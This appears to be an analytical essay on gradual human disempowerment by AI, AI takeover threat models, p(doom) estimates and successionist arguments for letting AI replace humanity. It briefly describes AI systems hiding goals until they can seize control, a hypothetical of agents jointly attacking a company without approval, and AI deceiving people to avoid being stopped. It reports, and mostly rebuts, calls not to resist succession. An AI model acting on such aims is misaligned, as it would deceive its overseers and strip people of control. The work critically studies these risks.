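A hypothetical democracy raises 80 per cent of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, and 20 per cent by taxing company profits. The figures are invented, but the steps follow Kulveit and colleagues.

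1. Firms replace workers with AI systems. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, and employers stop investing in their skills, which speeds up the replacement.
2. Revenue now comes mostly from the profits of companies that run AI, say 90 per cent against 10 per cent from people. A general strike used to threaten four-fifths of the government's income and now threatens a tenth.
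3. The government pays everyone an income out of the tax on AI. This prevents poverty, but it reverses the old dependence. The government used to need its citizens' money, and now they need the government's.
4. Ministries, courts and police forces adopt AI because it is cheap, fast and consistent. Fewer officials are left who could refuse an improper order, and better surveillance lets the police stop protests before they grow.
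5. Elections continue, but ministers rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws and to explain the existing ones. The companies that pay most of the tax have more to offer politicians than voters do.
6. Voters who dislike the result elect someone else, who inherits the same software, the same source of revenue and the same companies.

The problem is hard because people rely on the state to correct the economy just as the state is losing its own reasons to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this third step "shifting the burden".

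The last two steps of the argument are the weakest. A politician who needs votes has a reason to please voters wherever the government's revenue comes from. For these steps to follow, someone must weaken elections or make them meaningless. The argument establishes that this would become easier and safer for a government to do, which makes it more likely but not inevitable.

The best available comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes this comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care while giving citizens little political voice. The Gulf monarchies are therefore better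 evidence for comfortable dependence than for pricing out.

Norway further complicates the comparison, because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This fits *Position*'s conclusion that governments should pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens to do its work, staff its ministries and serve in its army, so it can't show how a democracy would fare if it didn't need them at all.

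Law and property also protect many people who produce nothing for sale, such as pensioners. Pensioners can't strike, but in many countries they are among the best-protected groups. They vote, their children care about them, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one later. If nearly everyone lived like a pensioner and a few companies paid for it, the payers would no longer be workers expecting a pension of their own. Still, votes, habit and affection have sustained enormous transfers for generations, which is a good reason to think that people would keep an income longer than their bargaining power.

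Private wealth might also protect people only partially. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats still lived very comfortably. Owning shares in AI companies might likewise preserve people's standard of living without giving them much say in decisions.

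### Why refusing to delegate is hard

People could decline to hand decisions to AI. The trouble is that firms and states that decline may lose to those that don't.

Suppose firms that keep people in charge of decisions and firms that leave decisions to AI start with equal shares of a market. If the human-run firms grow by 3 per cent a year and the AI-run firms by 5 per cent, the AI-run firms have about 72 per cent of the market after 50 years. If the AI-run firms grow by 13 per cent a year instead, they have 99 per cent. This can happen without any manager believing that human judgement is worthless, because the firms that rely on it end up with a smaller share of the market.

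The result depends on whether human oversight costs firms more than it saves them. Suppose that once in those 50 years the automated firms suffer a disaster that people would have prevented, and it destroys two-thirds of their business. At 5 per cent growth, they would end up slightly smaller than their cautious rivals. So competition removes people from decisions only where this is profitable even after the cost of accidents, or where somebody else bears that cost.

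Automated firms might also prefer to deal with one another. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies complete deals faster when the other side is automated too. Eventually these companies form a "production web" that makes what it needs and sells to itself. Its profits no longer depend on human customers, so it has no commercial reason to keep their air clean or their food cheap.

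Armed forces would be under pressure to hand decisions to AI systems mostly because they would have little time to respond to an attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate during the Cuban missile crisis and later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, he believed they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. If one state's AI systems can plan and launch an attack in minutes, its rival may let its own AI systems respond, even though both governments would prefer that people decided.

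Governments can sometimes agree to keep decisions under human control. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such agreements are easiest when the danger is obvious and few countries are involved. An agreement covering every purchasing department and tax office in the world is harder to imagine. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because people gain more by evading limits that cost more. If only some countries adopt limits, the countries where people have the least say may end up with the strongest economies.

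Individuals face a milder version of the same pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models, points out that taking an AI system's advice disempowers users if it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own, though taking advice is not disempowering in itself. If teams of people and AI systems worked faster and more cheaply than people alone, they would win customers even if their work reflected human values less well. More of the economy's important work would then drift away from what people value, even though people were still taking part in it.

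### How this differs from a seizure of power

In the more familiar scenario, an AI system hides goals that conflict with people's until it is strong enough to defeat everyone who resists, then takes control. Gradual disempowerment requires no such system and no single moment of takeover, so tests that catch disobedient AI systems would miss it completely.

Handing control to AI systems can also make a later takeover easier. Systems that already run a country's power stations, payments and weapons would have much less left to seize.

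People might also use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them. A completely loyal automated army and police force would end this dependence, and a company at the technological frontier might even build such a force from scratch. Nearly everyone would then lose power, even though the rulers would still be human.

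Suppose that hundreds of AI agents worked together to attack an outside company's computers during a test, without anyone's approval. That would show that AI agents can coordinate on harmful actions, but not that they seek lasting power or could hold it against people trying to take it back.

Optimists hope that aligned AI systems would defend people in either scenario. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI "delegates" that could represent ordinary people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. These could help a great deal, but companies and governments would have delegates too, probably with more computing power, so giving everyone a delegate wouldn't put them on an equal footing.

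Timing is another difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some decisions can't wait for aligned superintelligence, because they will come up before it exists or the chance to make them well will have passed by then. For instance, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will hold most of it. If AI advocates did their job so well that people stopped checking on them, the outcome would be close to comfortable dependence.

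### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's response, since every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. Workers have resisted machines before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

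Jedlička expects societies to split. People whose living depends on the AI industry would defend it, and people who had lost jobs or independence to it would resist. Some would become attached to AI companions, while others would react against machines that seemed to limit their freedom. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union's welfare systems might absorb a shock that caused unrest in the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party could slow deployment by decree. For disempowerment to be global and permanent, it would have to happen despite all of these differences.

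Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of superintelligence is enough to provoke a response that redirects AI development. If this happened early enough, predictions that people will lose power would help prevent that loss.

This is a gap in the original argument, and it should lower confidence that each step would lead smoothly to the next. It is less clear that conflict would save people. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was short-lived, that rulers who suppress an uprising can end up more secure, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Resistance also works best while the people resisting are still needed. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, won rules on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when the studios could not make films without them.

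The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, much as electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which people can grant or withhold. They expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI, and badly controlled systems to fail commercially because they are bad products.

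This is a claim about use, so rapid progress on tests does not refute it. Nor does slow adoption refute the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, which assumes incremental progress. The two accounts conflict over supervision. If supervising AI takes a large number of people with the authority to stop it, employers and governments will still need those people, and premise 2 will fail for as long as this lasts. If a supervisor approves thousands of decisions a day that nobody could check, the job pays a wage but carries little influence. How often supervisors overrule AI systems, and whether their firms can afford to let them, would be better evidence of human influence than the number of supervisors.

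### What people would lose, and how long they could get it back

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of decisions shrinks, which leads to comfortable dependence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, which leads to them being priced out. Several harms could follow from these two kinds of disempowerment, and they differ in how long people would have to undo them.

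Poverty is the easiest outcome to reverse, because a government can send people money within a month, although money can't make up for a childhood spent hungry. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from displaced workers to people who cannot afford to survive. No single AI system causes the harm on this path, so much of the protection has to come afterwards, by meeting people's needs and managing how society adopts AI. That remains possible as long as some government is able and willing to tax AI production. It could become unable if the owners moved production out of its reach, or unwilling if voters lost control of the government.

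Loss of political voice is harder to reverse, because people need a voice to get it back. Elections, courts, strikes and mass disobedience can all restore it, but they depend on people who can refuse orders, such as clerks who won't process them and soldiers who won't fire. People would therefore have to regain their voice before roughly the point at which a government can collect its revenue and police its territory without such people. After that, they would depend on outside help, the government's goodwill, or some limit that earlier generations had built into the AI systems. It is a separate question whether living under such a government would be a catastrophe if life were pleasant.

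If AI operations took over land and energy, a government could reserve some of both for people by law, or order data centres to close. People could restore fields and power lines within years, but the knowledge and equipment needed to feed billions might take much longer to rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy that earns little from human customers may stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. If nobody had trained as a farmer, engineer or mechanic for two generations, people would need AI systems' help to become independent of them. To keep the ability to support themselves, people would therefore have to act well before they lost the last of their farmland.

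Mass death could come from violent displacement or from an extreme form of pricing out. The species could still recover if enough survivors had land and were free to use it, so extinction needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. Gradual disempowerment offers one possible explanation, which is that the same economic pressure operates in every country and continues after the first disaster. But the last self-sufficient communities would die out only if an AI economy took over or poisoned nearly all the Earth's usable land.

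These harms would be an existential catastrophe if they became permanent. Past regimes have depended on supporters who could change their minds and rulers who eventually died. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could remove these sources of change. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that its officials never aged or became disloyal. Two states could also bind their automated armies to a treaty that neither could later escape, even if both regretted it. A world government would also have no foreign rivals.

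Nobody can be certain that control by automated police or armies would be permanent, because machines break down and a design that nobody can change may cope badly with surprises. But people could prevent such control only before they knew whether it would be bad, and its builders might sincerely describe it as a safeguard. Any government that automates its police or army could reasonably be required to leave people a way to reverse the decision, whatever else it promises.

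So premise 3 is well supported where the outcome is poverty, mass death or the loss of land and energy. These harms are grave, and they are hard to reverse if people lose their political voice first. For people who stay comfortable, the case for grave harm depends on how much having a say matters.

### How likely it is

Estimates of the danger became publicly controversial in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, published a post explaining his resignation. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far more, for an AI catastrophe. Researchers call such a number p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that these numbers are subjective, that no standard method exists for producing them, and that "doom" may mean extinction, the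 collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment.

The largest surveys also group extinction with disempowerment. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because one question covered both outcomes, we can't tell how likely respondents thought each was. Two people could both answer 5 per cent even if one was thinking almost entirely of extinction and the other of survivors losing power.

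Wording matters in other ways. When AI Impacts asked a different group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. That is higher than the median for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The surveys are good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but they don't reliably support any exact figure.

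In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American research institute RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. RAND could not rule this out but concluded that it would be immensely hard. An AI system would need to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running without human maintenance. The report gives no probability, and it mostly concerns deliberate destruction, so it is less useful for assessing a slow loss of land and food.

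Kulveit and colleagues quote one of the few estimates for a gradual route, from Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these cases. This is one researcher's judgement, and his dates require every step from automated industry to an uninhabitable planet to happen within about 25 years.

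It is possible to be more systematic by dividing the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They count four:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave people alone.
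- People can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Doom requires all four steps to fail, so its probability is the four chances of failure multiplied together. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, the probability of doom is about 6 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each step has a 10 per cent chance of success, and falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90 per cent chance. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree greatly about the probability of doom.

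The method is most useful for challenging confident optimists. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that science or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To bring the risk below 5 per cent, they must also believe that safe goals or reliable oversight would work more than 75 per cent of the time in the other 20 per cent of cases. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone has good grounds for much more confidence than that, and think a risk of at least 5 per cent is hard to avoid.

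In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the survival method tends to overestimate the danger, because it is easy to overlook ways of surviving. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems with bad goals, each of which stops the others from taking over. The older method, which starts from particular routes to disaster, tends to underestimate the danger because it misses routes that nobody has thought of. Dung therefore recommends using both, with the survival method giving an upper bound and the older method a lower one.

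Dung's example is a good answer to the fear that a single AI system will seize power. It is much less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which can happen because many systems compete and none is in charge. Rival AI systems could prevent one another from conquering the world and still collectively buy most of the world's assets.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar blind spot. It defines doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment and calculates it as

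p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance of transformative AI, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ and p₄ cover the ways in which a takeover could turn out badly, because the AI is not well aligned or does not accept correction. Both terms contain p₂. If AI systems never take over, the formula gives a probability of zero, even if their owners price everyone else out or a government with a robot army abolishes elections.

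Cappelen and colleagues also leave out part of the problem. Their 6 per cent covers extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom. That future is very close to comfortable dependence, and anyone who thinks it would be a catastrophe would need to add its probability to the 6 per cent.

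## The claim that humans are not the best possible outcome of intelligence

So far, this report has treated people's loss of income, power or life simply as a loss. Successionists reject premise 4, that nothing about what replaces people makes up for losing them. They usually start from the claim that humans are not the best possible outcome of intelligence. The argument has four steps.

- (a) Human minds are products of evolution, and many of their limits are accidental.
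- (b) The laws of physics allow minds that are more capable, and perhaps wiser or happier.
- (c) So nothing marks humans out as the best possible outcome of intelligence.
- (d) So it would be no loss, or even a gain, if such minds replaced humans.

Hardly anyone needs to reject (a), (b) or (c). The dispute is over the step from there to (d).

### What nearly everyone can accept

In the 2017 *Bioethics* paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller describes the human condition much as (a) does. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people age, want things they can't have, act against their own interests and are cruel to one another.

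The evidence for (b) is much better for intelligence than for wisdom or happiness. Machines already beat people at many mental tasks, and as Shapiro points out, no law of physics makes the human form the peak of intelligence. Nobody has built a machine known to be wise or happy, and it is an open question whether an AI system can feel anything. But (b) claims only that better minds are possible, and they needn't be machines, since a human with the usual abilities and no tendency to depression would count as one.

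That is enough to establish (c), because a single possible improvement on humans refutes the claim that they are the best possible outcome of intelligence. Medieval theologians who ranked angels above humans would have accepted (c).

But (c) is probably just as true of any artificial minds that replaced humans. If falling short of the best possible mind were a sufficient reason to be replaced, they would have to be replaced by something better, and so would their own successors. To stop this regress, a successionist has to say how much better a replacement must be and how much harm the change may do. Whether humans should be replaced depends on the same questions, which (c) doesn't answer.

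### Who welcomes a successor, and which one

Moravec saw robots as humanity's "mind children", so he thought their success would also be ours. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, opens with a passage from his book *Mind Children* in which he promises "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" or even "supernatural" future.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued to Patel that AI systems or augmented humans will inevitably take over. His reasons were that humanity has no unified government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. This is a forecast, and Sutton accepts that some of the possible outcomes are bad.

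Sutton gives different reasons for welcoming the change. He says that, from "the point of view of the universe", dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people could understand designed minds and improve them on purpose, though nobody understands present AI systems that well. He thinks people can choose to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AI systems may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession.

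Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about what should replace humans. He campaigns for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. *Vox*'s report *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. When one speaker suggested that AI could simply remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella also discussed forms of succession to avoid in a conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (January 2026). In an episode of Faggella's podcast, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astrophysicist Martin Rees says humans should step aside if the AIs are conscious.

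Evolution doesn't aim at anything, so it can't have given humanity the purpose of creating AI. Teslo quotes an opposing view from "The Silicon Man", an essay by Ginevra Davis, in which "man evolved to mine the silicon" and humans are an intermediary step, "a bootloader, if you will". But making something possible doesn't turn it into one's purpose. People have also carried rats to most of the world's island groups, and that doesn't make spreading rats humanity's purpose.

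According to a much-repeated story, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Teslo writes that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. Musk's ambiguous post about the "biological bootloader" therefore looked to many readers like a change of sides. Torres reports that Dean Ball, who works for Musk's competitor OpenAI, took the post to mean that people are building a successor species.

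Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", an online movement for faster technological progress, is the least selective about which successors to humans it would welcome. One of its founding texts, by a writer using the name Beff Jezos, claims that thermodynamics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, and that people should help this process along. By that standard, any successor that used enough energy would be acceptable. However, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I am not a successionist* reports that Jezos expects the winners to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience.

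Successionism appears to be rare, even in the AI industry. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats the label "cheerful apocalyptics" from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. The label covers people who want quite different things. Someone who would accept replacement only by conscious minds must reject empty succession, in which the machines experience nothing, while someone who values energy use has no reason to reject it. Shiller, who offers the most careful defence of replacement, rules out violent displacement.

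### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller starts from a common view about harming future people. Suppose a country can burn its coal now, which will make life much worse in 2200. Burning it also changes how people live, whom they meet and which children they have, so different people will exist in 2200. None of them will be worse off because of the coal, since without it they would never have been born. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin their world for a small gain today.

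If so, Shiller argues, people already accept that they should care how well off future generations are, whoever is in them. He then asks why this concern should extend only to preventing harm. When every choice leads to a different population, there is no fixed group whose well-being a choice could raise or lower, so one can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one. He concludes that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations whenever we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice.

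Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence holds that parents who can choose between possible children should choose the one likely to have the best life. Shiller applies the same reasoning to the whole species. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant human quality, and that leaving out the vices will be fairly easy. Such creatures could have much better lives than ours and might need less land and energy. Once people can build them, Shiller says, they should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to these creatures instead.

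Shiller's proposal is almost exactly the test case of peaceful succession. He doesn't want anyone to die early, to be forced into anything or to lose the right to have children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls replacing ourselves the "good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't claim that people would do wrong by refusing.

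Shiller considers three objections:

- *Imperfection makes life better.* A life without obstacles might be happy but empty. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles are good for them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of cancer.
- *People could improve themselves instead.* Shiller expects it to be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that evolved without any thought for repair. Even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland.
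- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* Artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do. And if the species itself has value, Shiller says, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it.

The reply about diversity shows that little of Shiller's case depends on humans disappearing. If a few human communities may remain, the issue is how many resources people should get, and he gives no argument that they should get none. His reply about self-improvement also depends on resources being scarce. If energy and land were plentiful, better minds could live alongside people without having to replace them.

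The weakest part of the argument is its claim of a "comparatively low cost". Shiller counts the comfort of the last generations, but many people also care about having grandchildren, or about their language, religion or craft continuing. If they would feel the end of these things as a disaster, the harm is great even if the last humans are well looked after, so the argument works best for people who no longer mind such an end.

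Shiller's argument may also prove too much. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that people should eliminate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject one of his assumptions, and he acknowledges that the whole paper can be read as such a reason.

### Winning and being better

Shiller imagines people designing their successors with great care, but AI systems could out-compete humans without anyone checking whether those systems have good lives or treat others well. Competition favors the systems that spread fastest, which are not necessarily the best ones. Torres compares the AI systems that successionists would release to an invasive species let loose on an island.

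A hypothetical example shows how better AI systems could lose to worse ones. Suppose that kindness would make AI systems worthy successors and that 99 per cent of them are kind, but that in each generation kind systems multiply by only 90 per cent as much as ruthless ones. After 50 generations about 34 per cent of systems are kind, and after 100 generations about a quarter of one per cent. If kindness instead gave an advantage of the same size, kind systems would take over almost completely. So even if better minds are possible, whether they win depends on whether the traits that make them better also help them compete.

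A successionist might reply that humans also won a competition, and that the same process produced friendship and music. This is true, and competition can have good results. But it also produced tapeworms, whose ancestors lost their guts because they could live on food that other animals had already digested. Humans are in any case a poor sample for judging the results of competition, because they are assessing one that they won.

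Winning, or using a lot of energy as a wildfire does, doesn't give anyone a reason to be glad about the winner. Someone could avoid the problem by defining "better" as whatever wins or uses the most energy, but that would only make the winner better by definition.

Patel objected that even if AI systems count as humanity's offspring, the Nazis were human too, and people would worry if they learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world as it is and that he thinks its present state is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that someone unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting a revolution.

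Patel has the stronger argument here. The worse things are now, the easier it is for a successor to improve on them, but that doesn't make any particular successor good. Sutton did agree that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. This fits badly with his forecast that the most intelligent systems will gain power whether or not anyone agrees to it.

### Whether intelligence brings good aims

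Step (d) would be much easier to defend if intelligence led to morality. Whatever won by being more intelligent would then also tend to be wiser about right and wrong. Some successionists rely on this idea when they argue that people shouldn't align AI with human values, because AI systems could become our moral superiors.

The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The standard example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and that turns the whole world, including people, into them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that "intelligence" means two things here. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. General intelligence covers every important mental ability, including the ability to think about ethics. A system with general intelligence should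 therefore be able to see that its goal is monstrous.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such a system could think about its goal but doubts that it would often change it. The system needs a standard to compare making paperclips with preserving ecosystems. While it is deciding, its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard changing goals is nearly always a mistake.

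In one exception, Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the system's code and offers to maintain 10^17 paperclips, in a heap the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, if the system switches to protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The system agrees at once, but it has accepted a bribe rather than gained any moral insight.

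Häggström's argument is weakest if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's goals. In that case a very intelligent system might discover that killing everyone is wrong, much as it might discover a theorem. Häggström treats this as unsettled. But the discovery would help only if the system acted on it, and people often do things they know are wrong. Education does not reliably prevent atrocities either, since eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

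None of this shows that intelligent machines will have bad aims. Developers can try to give them good ones. Patel compares this to raising children: parents can teach a child to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and still leave the choice of career to the child. But if AI successors need this kind of teaching to turn out well, it matters a great deal who trains them and under what pressure, and people have little reason to welcome whichever system happens to win.

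### Better for whom

Things are usually better or worse for someone. Shapiro accepts that machines will surpass people in nearly every ability that matters, but asks by whose standard humanity is inferior, and why being superior would entitle anything to take over the cosmos. Being faster and cleverer does not by itself give machines that right.

Sutton's "point of view of the universe" does not answer this, because the universe has no preferences. The phrase comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who used it to make the more modest claim that, from an impartial standpoint, one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. On Sidgwick's view, every human being still counts, and reaching the next stage of cosmic history has no extra value. Anyone who wants to replace people would have to count what those people would lose.

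Asking "for whom?" defeats appeals to cosmic destiny, but not Shiller's argument, which is about how well future lives go. If an outcome could be better only by being better *for* some particular person, then burning the coal would be fine, since the people of 2200 would owe their existence to it. Most people don't believe that. They think a world of healthy, contented people is better than a world of sick and miserable ones, even if the two worlds have no inhabitants in common. Shiller's argument requires only that kind of comparison.

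It also leaves successionists with a problem either way. If the only standards are what particular beings want, successors can be "better" only according to someone's preferences, and most humans would presumably prefer humans. Even if an independent standard exists, successionists still have to show that the machines that out-compete humans would meet it.

### Favouring one's own kind

People might be entitled to prefer humanity even if its successors would be better by a standard everyone accepts. *Why I am not a successionist* takes this view. Its writer agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans, but she would not sterilise or kill her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same about her species. She would accept gradual change in which each generation grows out of the last and approves of the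 next, as when humans descended from earlier apes. But she would reject the equivalent of chimpanzees raising llamas for meat until the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet.

One commenter answered that he has a natural urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. A preference isn't justified just because it is inborn, so anyone who defends loyalty to one's species has to explain why it is more like love of family than a desire for revenge.

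Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He denied that there is any cosmic standpoint from which humans could be more or less important. In his view, people value things from within human life, and caring about someone because they are human is a basic part of that life. Williams imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought that anyone who responded by weighing the merits of the aliens' case would have missed the point, and that the right question to ask them is which side they are on.

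Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the word "speciesism" famous, thinks this kind of loyalty is a prejudice. He believes similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, so a given amount of pain is equally bad in a human and a pig, just as it is in people of different races. Species can matter indirectly, because a being that plans years ahead has more to lose by dying, but it doesn't matter in itself. Shiller appeals to the same idea when he compares attachment to humanity with bias towards one's own race or sex.

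Singer's principle is a good reason to take artificial minds seriously if they have interests. It would be wrong to torture a conscious machine for fun, and the fact that it isn't human wouldn't excuse it. But the principle isn't enough to support Page's view, because humans also have interests, including an interest in not being killed or starved, and equal consideration protects those too. Objecting to machines wiping out humanity doesn't by itself make someone a speciesist, just as a villager who objects to a massacre by outsiders isn't a racist for doing so.

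Peaceful succession is harder for Singer's opponents to object to, because it overrides nobody's interests. Their remaining objection is a preference that the minds of the distant future be human, which looks more like the favouritism Singer criticises.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of conserving existing value may be relevant here. He argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who cherishes a painting doesn't value it only for how beautiful it is, and wouldn't exchange it whenever a more beautiful one became available. A comment on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* expresses a similar feeling about an imagined forest that is better than any real one. The commenter would be delighted for it to exist and would let it replace many poorer forests, but not all of them.

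Cohen's argument for a bias in favour of what already exists applies to human languages, friendships and ways of raising children. The argument doesn't depend on a special regard for one's own species, so a visiting alien could have the same reason to want human life to continue. But Cohen didn't make the bias absolute, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it. The argument would also support preserving artificial minds if they came to exist and flourish.

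Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, go further than Cohen. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and would consider an artificial successor only if some other threat, such as an incurable virus, had brought humanity to the edge of extinction. A successor would then preserve something that would otherwise vanish. *Why I am not a successionist* makes the same exception. Accepting a successor when extinction is already near is quite different from choosing to be replaced, and people who call both "succession" can easily misunderstand one another.

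Partiality therefore gives people a good reason to refuse to be replaced, but it doesn't prove that the world would be worse without them. A parent can rightly save her own child from a fire before a stranger's without believing that her child is worth more. But if people may put their own kind first simply because it is theirs, artificial minds might claim the same right. People would then have no argument against them and could rely only on whatever power they still had.

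### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, explains why successionism appeals to people. He treats ideas as spreading or dying out according to what they do for the people who hold them, and he explicitly sets aside whether they are true.

Most people who build AI know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours might take control. They want to think of themselves as good, so working to create such minds is uncomfortable. Anyone who follows AI closely may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of a disaster and reluctant to be on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves all of these feelings because it holds that the builder is a hero, the outcome is destined and the future will be good. It draws on ideas and attitudes that are already circulating, including disgust at human cruelty,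 the campaign against speciesism and the image of machines as our children. Kulveit adds that chatbots may also spread the idea, usually in milder talk of partnership between humans and AI.

The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. It fits AI developers best and explains Moravec less well, since he was looking forward to robot heirs decades before anyone could build them. Even if the explanation were entirely correct, it would not weaken the argument, because people can believe true things for comforting reasons. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately, in an appendix.

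If he is right that people in AI laboratories would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, then its popularity among them is weak evidence for it, however much they know about the technology. The nearly universal belief that humans are irreplaceable is also weak evidence against successionism, because nearly everyone has a motive to hold that belief.

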